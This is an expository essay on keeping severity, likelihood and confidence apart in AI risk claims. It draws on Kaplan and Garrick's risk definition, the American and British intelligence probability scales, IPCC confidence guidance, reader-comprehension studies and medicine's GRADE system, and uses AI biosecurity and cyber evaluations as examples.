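# Keeping stakes and certainty apart in AI safety claims

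## What a claim about risk has to say

A claim about risk from artificial intelligence usually combines several judgements: how bad an outcome would be, how probable it is, how good the evidence is and, often, whether somebody should act. These judgements vary independently. A terrible outcome may be very improbable, or nobody may know how to estimate its probability, and a government deciding whether to restrict a model would want to know which. Medicine, intelligence analysis and climate science all have conventions for separating such judgements, but some writing on AI safety still puts them all into one phrase, such as "high risk".

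These claims appear in four main kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its safeguards and tests, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could help cause serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent system card. A risk report argues for an overall level of risk from a developer's models. In a threat assessment, an agency or company judges what hostile actors do or will do. An interpretability finding is a result about a model's internal workings, for instance that a certain pattern of activity appears when the model deceives someone.

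A reader of the sentence "this model poses a high risk of biological misuse" learns only the general subject and that the author is worried. The misuse might be a failed attempt to make a toxin in a kitchen or the release of a pandemic virus. "High" might mean probable, severe, or just more probable than with last year's model. The author may have run laboratory studies or be repeating a colleague's hunch. The reader also cannot tell whether the author wants the developer to withhold the model, monitor its users, or wait.

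*Severity*, or stakes, is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. A claim about severity has to name a definite outcome and a unit of harm. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Likelihood* is how probable the outcome is, in words or numbers. It means little unless the claim specifies the event and the period. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, a system can look safe if the event is "this interaction causes harm" and dangerous if the event is "some interaction causes harm during the year". Suppose one conversation in ten million causes harm and a service handles a billion conversations a year. The first probability is then 0.00001% and the second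 is practically 100%, with about a hundred harmful conversations expected that year.

*Confidence*, or certainty, is how well the evidence supports a judgement, which may itself be an estimate of likelihood. Two people can both put the chance of an accident at one in twenty, but if one counted ten thousand cases and the other thought for a moment, the first estimate deserves more confidence.

The recommended action is separate from both severity and confidence, because it depends on the drawbacks of a precaution as well as on the danger. A *merged claim* is a statement from which readers cannot tell severity and confidence apart.

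OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) makes several claims that are easy to confuse in retelling. It said that the company expected upcoming models to reach "High" levels of capability in biology, the threshold at which OpenAI's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The policy associates this ability with a significantly increased likelihood of attacks, but gives no number for the increase. The announcement also said that the company's assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" and could not definitively predict real-world misuse, but that the company would prepare anyway because of the stakes.

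Under OpenAI's framework, "High" describes what a model can do. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) turned this label for ability into a label for risk when it reported that the models would "reach a high level of risk". The article explained further down that the worry was about help to novices in the absence of safeguards, so people who read that far could recover the original meaning, but people who read only the headline could not. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) created the same difficulty that December, because readers could easily take "likely" for the chance of a damaging attack.

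### Kaplan and Garrick's definition

Specialists have never settled on one meaning of "risk". The Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define the word soon after its founding. The committee laboured for four years and gave up, as Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled, and asked only that each author explain his own usage. The definition that has lasted best comes from two engineers who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

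R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The list also needs an entry for scenarios nobody has thought of, and the analyst must assign that entry a probability too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the scheme to AI with little change.

Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as a set of scenarios, each paired with the damage it would cause, without their probabilities. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. The distinction fits AI models rather well. A finding that a model could help a novice make a pathogen describes a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who has access to the model, how many of them want to do harm and how well the safeguards hold.

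Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Multiplication treats a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as the same whenever the products match. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, still defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. This has a practical advantage, since a regulator who wants to set a risk budget needs quantities that can be added. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst can reduce a set of triplets to one number, but warned that doing so loses a great deal of information. Their view may also be closer to ordinary usage, as *Varieties of Risk*, a work of philosophy, cites some evidence that the expected-harm definition is a recent technical one with little connection to everyday judgements of risk.

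None of this yet includes confidence. Kaplan and Garrick noticed the gap because whenever they presented a result, somebody asked how confident they were in it. Their answer was to imagine taking the same course of action a great many times and counting how often each scenario occurs. That count gives a frequency, φᵢ. Nobody has run the experiment, so the analyst does not know φᵢ and describes what is known about it with a curve showing how plausible each possible value is. The single probability in each triplet gives way to that curve:

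R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

The width of the curve represents confidence. The curve is wide when there is little evidence, and Kaplan wrote that it would shrink to a spike with plenty. Its average is the single probability from the first definition, so the second definition contains the first. Only the second definition distinguishes a 1% based on long records from a 1% based on guesswork.

The vocabulary can confuse readers. Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" for a state of confidence and "frequency" for what repeated trials would show. Both are likelihoods. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists use separate terms in their published scales for how well the evidence supports a likelihood.

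Some risk researchers doubt that a curve is enough. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven writes a probability as P(A | K), the probability of an event A given background knowledge K. Aven observes that an assessor can always produce such a number, however poor K is. An assumption can make that number tiny. Aven would call a food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) questioned whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. Kaplan and Garrick, by contrast, held that when data are short, there is nothing to use except probability.

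AI provides good examples for people who doubt that a probability curve alone can convey how strong the evidence is. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) note in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that anyone can foresee people tricking a general-purpose model into writing malicious software, but it is unclear how to assign that a probability before the model is widely used. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a workable compromise. They ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in separate broad bands, each perhaps a factor of ten wide, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each placement. Readers of risk claims don't have to settle the philosophical dispute, since both sides want the strength of the evidence stated.

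### Two risks with the same expected deaths

Consider two invented risks, one to a town on a river and one to a large country.

| | Flood | Release of an engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1,000 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |
| Likelihood in a year | 1% | 0.001% |
| Expected deaths in a year | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence | 25 years of records from 200 similar towns | Three specialists' judgements |
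| Range for the likelihood | About 0.7% to 1.3% | 0.0001% to 0.01% |
| Range for expected deaths | About 7 to 13 | 1 to 100 |

The flood records cover 5,000 town-years and contain 50 floods of this size, which gives the 1%. If the towns are alike and the climate is steady, chance variation in the count gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. There are no past events to count for the pathogen, so its estimate relies on three specialists, who put the chance at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The highest judgement is a hundred times the lowest. The 10 expected deaths come from taking the middle one. Averaging the three probabilities instead gives 0.0037% and 37 expected deaths, nearly four times as many. The choice of method could not change the flood estimate this much.

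An official could reasonably call either the flood or the pathogen "high risk", because the town has about a one in four chance of losing a thousand people over thirty years, and the pathogen could kill a million. Another official could call both risks low, since both disasters are very unlikely to happen next year. Someone who hears only "high" or "low" cannot tell which disaster is a thousand times worse, which is a thousand times more probable, or which estimate might change sharply next month. Another year of river records will barely change the flood estimate, whereas one good study could shift the pathogen estimate tenfold in either direction. That uncertainty is a reason to commission the study, and the figure of 10 expected deaths doesn't show it.

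The two tens also don't determine how much to spend on each. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that a risk can be acceptable only in light of the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The action threshold, the likelihood at which a precaution becomes worth its cost, falls as the stakes rise.

"High-risk" is no clearer as a legal category. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Zanotti and colleagues show that systems can be labelled high-risk for quite different reasons. A fault in software that manages road traffic can kill people directly. A recommendation system on a very large platform may do little harm to any one user but reaches an enormous number of them. A robot in elderly care may count as risky mainly because the people around it are frail.

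### Three errors

The first error is to treat a risk as well established because the outcome would be grave. Someone might write, for example, "An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so the danger from this model is beyond dispute." The first clause is about severity and may well be true, but it doesn't support the conclusion, which needs evidence about this model.

Headlines can also drop the uncertainty from a claim. In the system card *ChatGPT agent*, for a model that could operate a web browser and a computer terminal, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence" of the ability in question. Semafor's headline was *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), although the article's first sentence said only that the model "might" raise the risk.

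The opposite mistake is to treat weak evidence as low risk, as in "Our tests found no sign that the model can help an attacker, so the risk is low." Whether this conclusion follows depends on how likely the tests were to find such a sign. Kaplan illustrates this with a toxicology experiment in which a hundred mice receive a small dose and none falls ill. If the true rate of illness were one in ten, a clean result would be almost impossible, so the experiment rules out that rate. But a clean result would occur about 90% of the time if the rate were one in a thousand, and about 99% of the time if it were one in ten thousand. The result hardly helps distinguish those two rates, and the difference matters a great deal for a substance that millions of people will swallow.

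A null result can be strong evidence against a high failure rate but almost no evidence about a low one. OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, noting that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". To rule out a capability, a tester has to show that the model lacks it, and failing to observe it is not enough.

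A likelihood also doesn't show how confident the forecasters are, though people read it that way. If a panel gives only a 5% chance of an attack, a reader may conclude that its members are unsure. They may be, but the 5% does not show it. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, and few probabilities are better established, while a forecast of 95% can come from a single expert who is prone to overreact.

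Readers also make the opposite mistake, taking a remark about evidence for an estimate of likelihood. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which was then unreleased. "Critical" is the level above "High" in OpenAI's framework. The statement meant that the evidence so far did not exclude the capability. It gave no probability, though some readers will have taken it to mean a remote possibility and others a near-admission. According to the system card of 3 September, Astra had met the Critical threshold. The August statement would have been just as accurate if the later assessment had found that Astra did not meet it.

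## Stating likelihood and confidence: the intelligence and climate scales

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists often brief governments when the evidence is incomplete, and both professions have written conventions for reporting likelihood and confidence separately. Each convention has a scale of words that stand for ranges of probability, and a shorter scale for the strength of the evidence. An author writing about AI can borrow either convention, though years of use have exposed weaknesses in both, some of them serious.

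### The American and British intelligence scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies and sets their standards of analysis. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, provides a seven-step scale with two sets of probability words and a numerical range for each step. In Britain, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) has its own seven-step scale, the "probability yardstick".

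| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
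| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands share endpoints, so an analyst can call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". There are gaps between the British bands, and an analyst who estimates 22% has to round. "Realistic possibility" probably confuses outsiders most. It means a chance slightly below even, but it sounds as if it only means that something could happen. An American analyst would call the lower half of that range "unlikely" and the upper half a "roughly even chance". Readers will meet the phrase in AI threat assessments, since the British cyber-security agency uses the yardstick too.

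PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. It also warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating one and are very common in writing on AI risk.

Directive 203 is vaguer about confidence. Confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example but never defines the levels. It does require analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and to explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also list the signs that would change their minds. British analysts choose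 between High, Moderate and Low using a checklist that covers the information, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A fast-changing subject can therefore lower confidence even when the sources are good, which matters for anyone judging AI models that developers replace every few months.

The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This invented sentence breaks the rule: "We assess with moderate confidence that criminals are likely to use an AI model to find a serious flaw in a popular program next year." Some readers will take "moderate" as a correction to "likely", and others will treat the two words as one vague expression of belief. An analyst could instead write: "Criminals are likely to use an AI model to find a serious flaw in a popular program next year. We have moderate confidence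 in this judgement, because two independent sources describe attempts but neither saw one succeed." The second version has room for a reason, which is more informative than the word "moderate".

### From the Iraq estimate to the 2015 rule

Decades earlier, in January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had begun adding two labels to some reports: a percentage for the probability of a judgement, and a letter (A, B or C) for confidence in the source material. It then surveyed 750 readers. According to Marchio (2014), *If the Weatherman Can*, 128 replied, and most of them liked the percentages but showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. The agency dropped the letters that July and kept the percentages. Only 17% of the readers answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what readers in general want, but it was an early sign that confidence would be harder to convey than probability.

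The present rule grew out of the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes, a joint judgement by the American agencies. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces its list of confidence levels. The list gave "moderate confidence" to the judgement that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet "but is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009". A reader cannot tell whether "moderate" applied to the absence of a weapon, to the forecast or to both. The "low confidence" entries included "When Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction", which is a topic rather than a judgement. The list gave "high confidence" to the judgement that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Searchers found none after the invasion, so a judgement labelled "high confidence" can still be wrong. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision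 Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director, who thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

The public did not see the list before the war. The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, and the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared it with the classified text. The CIA had removed the confidence levels, left out the dissents of whole agencies, and deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" became a flat statement that it had. The public version also added phrases about danger to Americans at home, for example that Iraq could deliver biological weapons "potentially against the US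 Homeland". These changes made the stakes seem higher and hid the doubts. However, the public version also omitted an alarming estimate that Iraq probably held at least 100 tons of chemical agents.

Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring agencies to check whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The first Directive 203, issued in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence, again without defining the levels. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released under the freedom-of-information law, senior readers complained that they could not understand the confidence statements, and Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013. The guidance distinguished the probability of an event from the analyst's conviction in a judgement, which he tied mainly to trust in the sources.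 He ordered separate statements of probability and conviction in the President's Daily Brief and in the reports of the National Intelligence Council, and ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in the 2015 directive.

### The climate panel's procedure

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has its authors assess the evidence before they assign a probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out this procedure, and the IPCC kept it for its Sixth Assessment Report.

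A team of authors first grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It grades agreement separately as low, medium or high. The team then uses these two grades to choose a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this choice, so two teams may give the same pair of grades different levels of confidence, provided that confidence tends to rise with evidence and agreement.

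The grades also determine what the team may publish. With robust evidence and high agreement, the team reports a level of confidence or a probability. If only one grade is the highest, it still reports one of these where it can, and otherwise prints the grades, for instance "robust evidence, medium agreement". With limited evidence and low agreement, it prints only the grades. The note has no explicit rule for the combinations in between, such as medium evidence with medium agreement.

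The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* says that a team may state a likelihood only if it has information about probabilities and its confidence is high or very high. The team may then leave out the confidence level. In an IPCC report, "likely" without a confidence level should therefore imply good evidence, but that implication is lost when a journalist copies the word into an article. IPCC authors also do not always follow the rule. One published sentence calls it "very unlikely" that average warming in 2016–2035 will exceed 1.5 °C, but with only "medium confidence".

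| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Narrower IPCC ranges fall within wider ones, whereas the intelligence bands are adjacent. A 97% chance therefore counts as "likely" on the IPCC scale, although "extremely likely" is more exact, while Directive 203 doesn't class it as "likely" at all. A 60% chance is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An author who borrows one of these words for a claim about AI should name the scale or, preferably, give the numbers.

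The IPCC's 2005 guidance also tied each confidence level to a probability, which made confidence easy to confuse with likelihood. In 2010 a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC then made confidence purely qualitative.

### One finding, step by step

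The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water northwards. The IPCC has judged with high confidence that the circulation is "very unlikely" to collapse abruptly this century under the scenarios it considered. The details below are invented to show how a team could arrive at such a finding.

The team first defines the event as an abrupt collapse of the current before 2100 under a named set of emissions scenarios. It has runs from 30 climate models, some years of direct measurements, and traces of past collapses in ocean sediment. Most of the models leave out meltwater from Greenland, so the team rates the evidence as medium. The current weakens without collapsing in 28 of the 30 models, and specialists mostly accept that result, so the team rates agreement as high. It chooses high confidence, though the guidance would also allow another team to choose medium because of the missing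 meltwater.

Next, the team estimates the likelihood. It can't use the share of models, two out of thirty or about 7%, as the probability, because models that share code and omissions are not independent trials. Each member therefore writes down their own estimate before the group discusses it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The estimates run from 2% to 9%, all within the 0–10% range for "very unlikely", so the team uses that term and explains in the chapter how it weighed the evidence, including the missing meltwater.

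Now suppose there were only four models, two of them showed a collapse, and the specialists' estimates ran from 1% to 60%. The team would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" without adding a likelihood term. It could not write "about as likely as not", because the guidance forbids using that phrase to express a lack of knowledge. Many claims about new AI capabilities resemble this second case. Under the IPCC procedure, OpenAI would have graded the evidence and the agreement instead of stating that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

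The consequences of a collapse should be stated as a separate finding. A team may be very confident that northern Europe would cool if the current collapsed, and still think a collapse very unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to evaluate such conditional findings separately from the findings they depend on, and suggest that this may be especially useful for high-consequence outcomes. The advice also applies to a claim such as "a stolen model could help terrorists make a pathogen", which needs evidence both that the model could be stolen and that it could help.

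### Can likelihood and confidence be separated?

The National Intelligence University paper, which covers information up to April 2019, concludes that the 2015 rule did not end the confusion, as agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels measured. All of them looked mainly at the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default. A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that the factors that make an event look probable often also make an analyst confident. The paper draws on past reports, internal discussions and readers' complaints, but does not count how often people misunderstood statements. This evidence shows that the confusion persisted, but not how much harm it did.

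The paper illustrates the difficulty with two invented countries. According to the paper, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is plausible when followed by a statement of moderate confidence, but "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is "nonsensical" when followed by a statement of low confidence. The paper lists four options for agencies. They could support the present levels with clearer common criteria and test those criteria before adopting them, refine the concept of confidence, replace confidence levels with another device, or do nothing. The paper leans towards refining or replacing, suggesting that the concept is at fault and that better instructions would not fix it.

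Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that "confidence" covers at least three things: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. The hunt for Osama bin Laden in 2011 involved all three. They report that estimates of the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and that the president found the discussion confusing, even misleading. The evidence was circumstantial and opinions differed widely. By that spring, however, the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more, so waiting had lost most of its value. Only this third factor favoured acting, and a single label of "low confidence" would have hidden it.

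The distinction also shows when the "nonsensical" statement makes sense. Suppose analysts put the chance of invasion at 97% but admit that the right figure, given the evidence, might be something else. As with Kaplan and Garrick's curve, their 97% is the average of the figures they consider, weighted by plausibility. Let q be the weight they give to figures of 50% or lower. Even if every other figure were 100%, the average could be at most

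0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q

For this to reach 97%, q cannot exceed 6%. So the analysts cannot estimate 97% and also think it quite plausible that the right figure is 50%. Similarly, if they see a one in five chance that next week's reports will lower their estimate to 50%, their estimate today should be 90% or lower. So if low confidence means a wide range of reasonable opinion, or a large expected shift, it clashes with "almost certainly", and the university paper is right.

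A very high or very low probability is compatible with low confidence if low confidence means that little evidence bears on the particular case. A doctor can tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease simply because few people have it. A battery of tests might barely change that probability, but it would give the doctor evidence about this patient. Similarly, Sylvania might have invaded on the same national holiday in 29 of the past 30 years. If that holiday were tomorrow and there were no reports from the border, the record would make an invasion almost certain, but an analyst who grades confidence by current sources would have to report low confidence.

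In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. By Hayden's later account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, he told the president that the site was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead, "so I can only give this to you with low confidence". Bush replied that low confidence made a pre-emptive strike hard to justify, and did not order one. The reactor also seemed to be years from producing weapons-grade material, so he had time to wait. This is one participant's recollection, but it shows that a decision-maker can use a judgement that combines high likelihood with low confidence when the briefer explains what evidence is missing.

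Very small probabilities leave more room for doubt than the invasion example suggests. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 can consistently give up to a one in ten chance that the true figure is ten times higher. That difference is tiny in percentage points, but it multiplies the expected deaths by ten. It is therefore meaningful, and often important, to describe a catastrophe as "remote, with low confidence", as long as the author gives the range of probabilities.

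Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can handle these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three invented decisions, including a hostage rescue. The rescue scenario put the chance that the hostages were in the compound at either 60% or 75%. It also included three statements, varied at random, about the reliability of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more. All three aspects of confidence influenced how the professionals judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts. The results are encouraging, but a short survey lacks the pressure of a real decision, and the hostage scenario used moderate probabilities, where combining likelihood and confidence causes the least trouble. Friedman and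 Zeckhauser knew of no real case in which officials had discussed all three aspects together.

### How IPCC authors use their own words

Climate scientists also let their confidence affect their judgments of likelihood. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports. In 2018, 346 people opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Familiarity with the guidance ranged from 87% among physical scientists to 64% among social scientists and engineers. About half of the social scientists and engineers said they always or very frequently followed it, compared with 81% of the physical scientists.

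The researchers also asked each expert what range of probabilities they would assign to "likely" and "very unlikely" when the term came with a level of confidence. They counted an answer as correct if the whole range fell inside the official one.

| Wording | Answers inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
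| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This is a strict test, since someone who answers "60 to 80%" for "likely" fails it. The drop from high to medium confidence is more revealing than the low scores, because the official range is the same at both confidence levels. With medium confidence, the experts widened their ranges and moved them towards 50%. But a team that chose "very unlikely" should already have allowed for weaker evidence, so a reader who shifts the number again counts that weakness twice. Authors can make this less likely by stating a range wide enough for the evidence to support. A team with only medium confidence in "very unlikely" (0–10%) may well have high confidence in "unlikely" (0–33%).

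The experts were also reluctant to omit a confidence level. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the guidance calls for reporting only those two grades, but only 12% declined to assign a confidence level. One respondent never used the confidence scale and objected that evidence and agreement cannot "be squashed into a single confidence statement". Another complained that the media and the public often use uncertainty statements to dismiss the IPCC's findings altogether.

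### How readers interpret the probability words

People outside the IPCC depart even further from the official meanings. The largest study surveyed more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. Ho, Budescu and colleagues analysed its American, British and Australian samples in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind. Between 162 and 217 people in each country judged each word. Although participants had the official table to hand, only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the official ranges. The Australian figure is outside its published margin of error, about 29% to 38%, so one of those numbers must be wrong.

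The IPCC scale assigns more extreme probabilities to its strong terms than people ordinarily do. Judging by the American answers, people use "very likely" for anything above about 75%, while the IPCC reserves it for 90% and above. Ho and colleagues built a new scale from those answers and tested it on the British and Australian samples. Agreement between people's estimates and the scale rose, but only to 43% at best. Better definitions help, but much of the problem apparently comes from expressing likelihood in words at all.

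The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises several experiments in which readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. If an author describes an AI catastrophe as "very unlikely" and means 2%, many readers will probably assume a higher figure.

Printing the numbers beside the words works better than putting them in a separate table. In an earlier experiment on IPCC sentences, 40% of estimates matched the official meaning when the range appeared in brackets after the word, against 27% when readers had to click a link for the table, which they did about one time in eight. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test of Directive 203 with 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, and sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each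 reader's range overlapped with the official one. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the directive specifies 5–20%, would score 53%. The average was 32% for words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. A link to the table, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference.

Another experiment, with 1,202 online participants and a NATO scale, gave a similar result. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the Wintle data, reports that readers understood numerical ranges, with or without words, better than words alone. It raises the possibility of dropping the words.

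Professional training does not remove the problem. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts which probabilities best fitted each term. "Remote chance" averaged 28% among the Canadians and 17% among the British, although the American scale caps it at 5%. The samples are small, and the Canadians rated only multiples of ten, which made a band as narrow as 1–5% hard to match, but 28% is still far above 5%. A former analyst has proposed in The Cipher Brief that the agencies cut their seven bands to four. The British answers give some support to this, because average agreement with the American ranges rose from 53% to 81% when Ho and colleagues left out "remote chance" and "almost certain". But agreement rose because those were the two terms that hardly anyone matched, and people who write about catastrophes need a term for remote chances.

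### Rare events and severity

Even the full scales are too coarse at low probabilities, where precision matters most in AI safety. In the earlier example, the flood had a yearly probability of 1% and the engineered pathogen 0.001%. A British analyst would call both a "remote chance", and an IPCC author could call both "exceptionally unlikely", although the flood is a thousand times more likely. For rare disasters, an author therefore has to give a number or at least an order of magnitude.

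Neither convention grades severity. ODNI asks analysts to take special care over alternative outcomes when an improbable event could have a large impact, and Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on improbable extremes for the same reason. They also reserve findings of low confidence for "areas of major concern". High stakes can thus justify including a poorly supported finding, but they should not raise the confidence or likelihood assigned to it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that people may interpret the same probability word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are, which is another reason to print the numbers.

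Organisations that need to grade severity add a separate scale for it. The IPCC shows levels of climate risk in a colour-coded diagram. The British government uses the intelligence yardstick to score the likelihood of terrorist and cyber attacks for its register of national risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* then places each attack on the same matrix as floods and accidents, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

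## Grading severity separately from evidence: medicine, software security and cancer research

Doctors who write treatment guidelines have to consider severity as well as evidence, because a drug that prevents strokes and a drug that prevents headaches deserve different advice even when the trials are equally good. Programmers with several hundred security warnings need to know which ones could let an attacker into the database. Both professions have ways to rate severity and evidence separately. Cancer researchers publish a scale that rates only the strength of the evidence, and in 2015 several newspapers mistook it for a scale of danger.

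### Three ratings in medicine

In 2000 a group of doctors and methodologists began work on GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Earlier systems often failed to separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, as Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) explain in *GRADE Handbook*. A GRADE panel rates the importance of each outcome, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately. More than 110 guideline organisations now endorse GRADE, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*.

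The panel lists outcomes before it reviews the evidence. It must choose them by how much they matter to patients, not by whether researchers have measured them, and it can score each from 1 to 9. A score of 7 to 9 makes an outcome critical to the decision, 4 to 6 makes it important, and outcomes that score lower are left out of the evidence table. The score is a reasonable proxy for severity, although it ranks outcomes only for one decision. If nobody has studied an important outcome, it still gets a row in the table, which is left empty.

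An AI developer who followed this rule would list "a novice produces a working pathogen" as a critical outcome. If the only evidence were scores on a written exam, the developer could enter them in that row but would have to give the evidence a lower rating, because an exam is only a substitute for laboratory work.

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists the reasons a panel may then lower or raise the rating.

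| Reason | Effect on certainty | Example from a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | Graders knew which participants had used the model |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | Two laboratories find a large benefit to attackers and two find none |
| Indirectness | Lowers | A written exam stands in for laboratory work |
| Imprecision | Lowers | Each group had twelve participants |
| Publication bias | Lowers | Developers publish only their reassuring tests |
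| Large effect | Raises | Nearly everyone with the model succeeds and almost no one without it |
| Dose-response | Raises | Success climbs steadily with hours of use |
| Confounding that would shrink the effect | Raises | The group with the model had less training and still did better |

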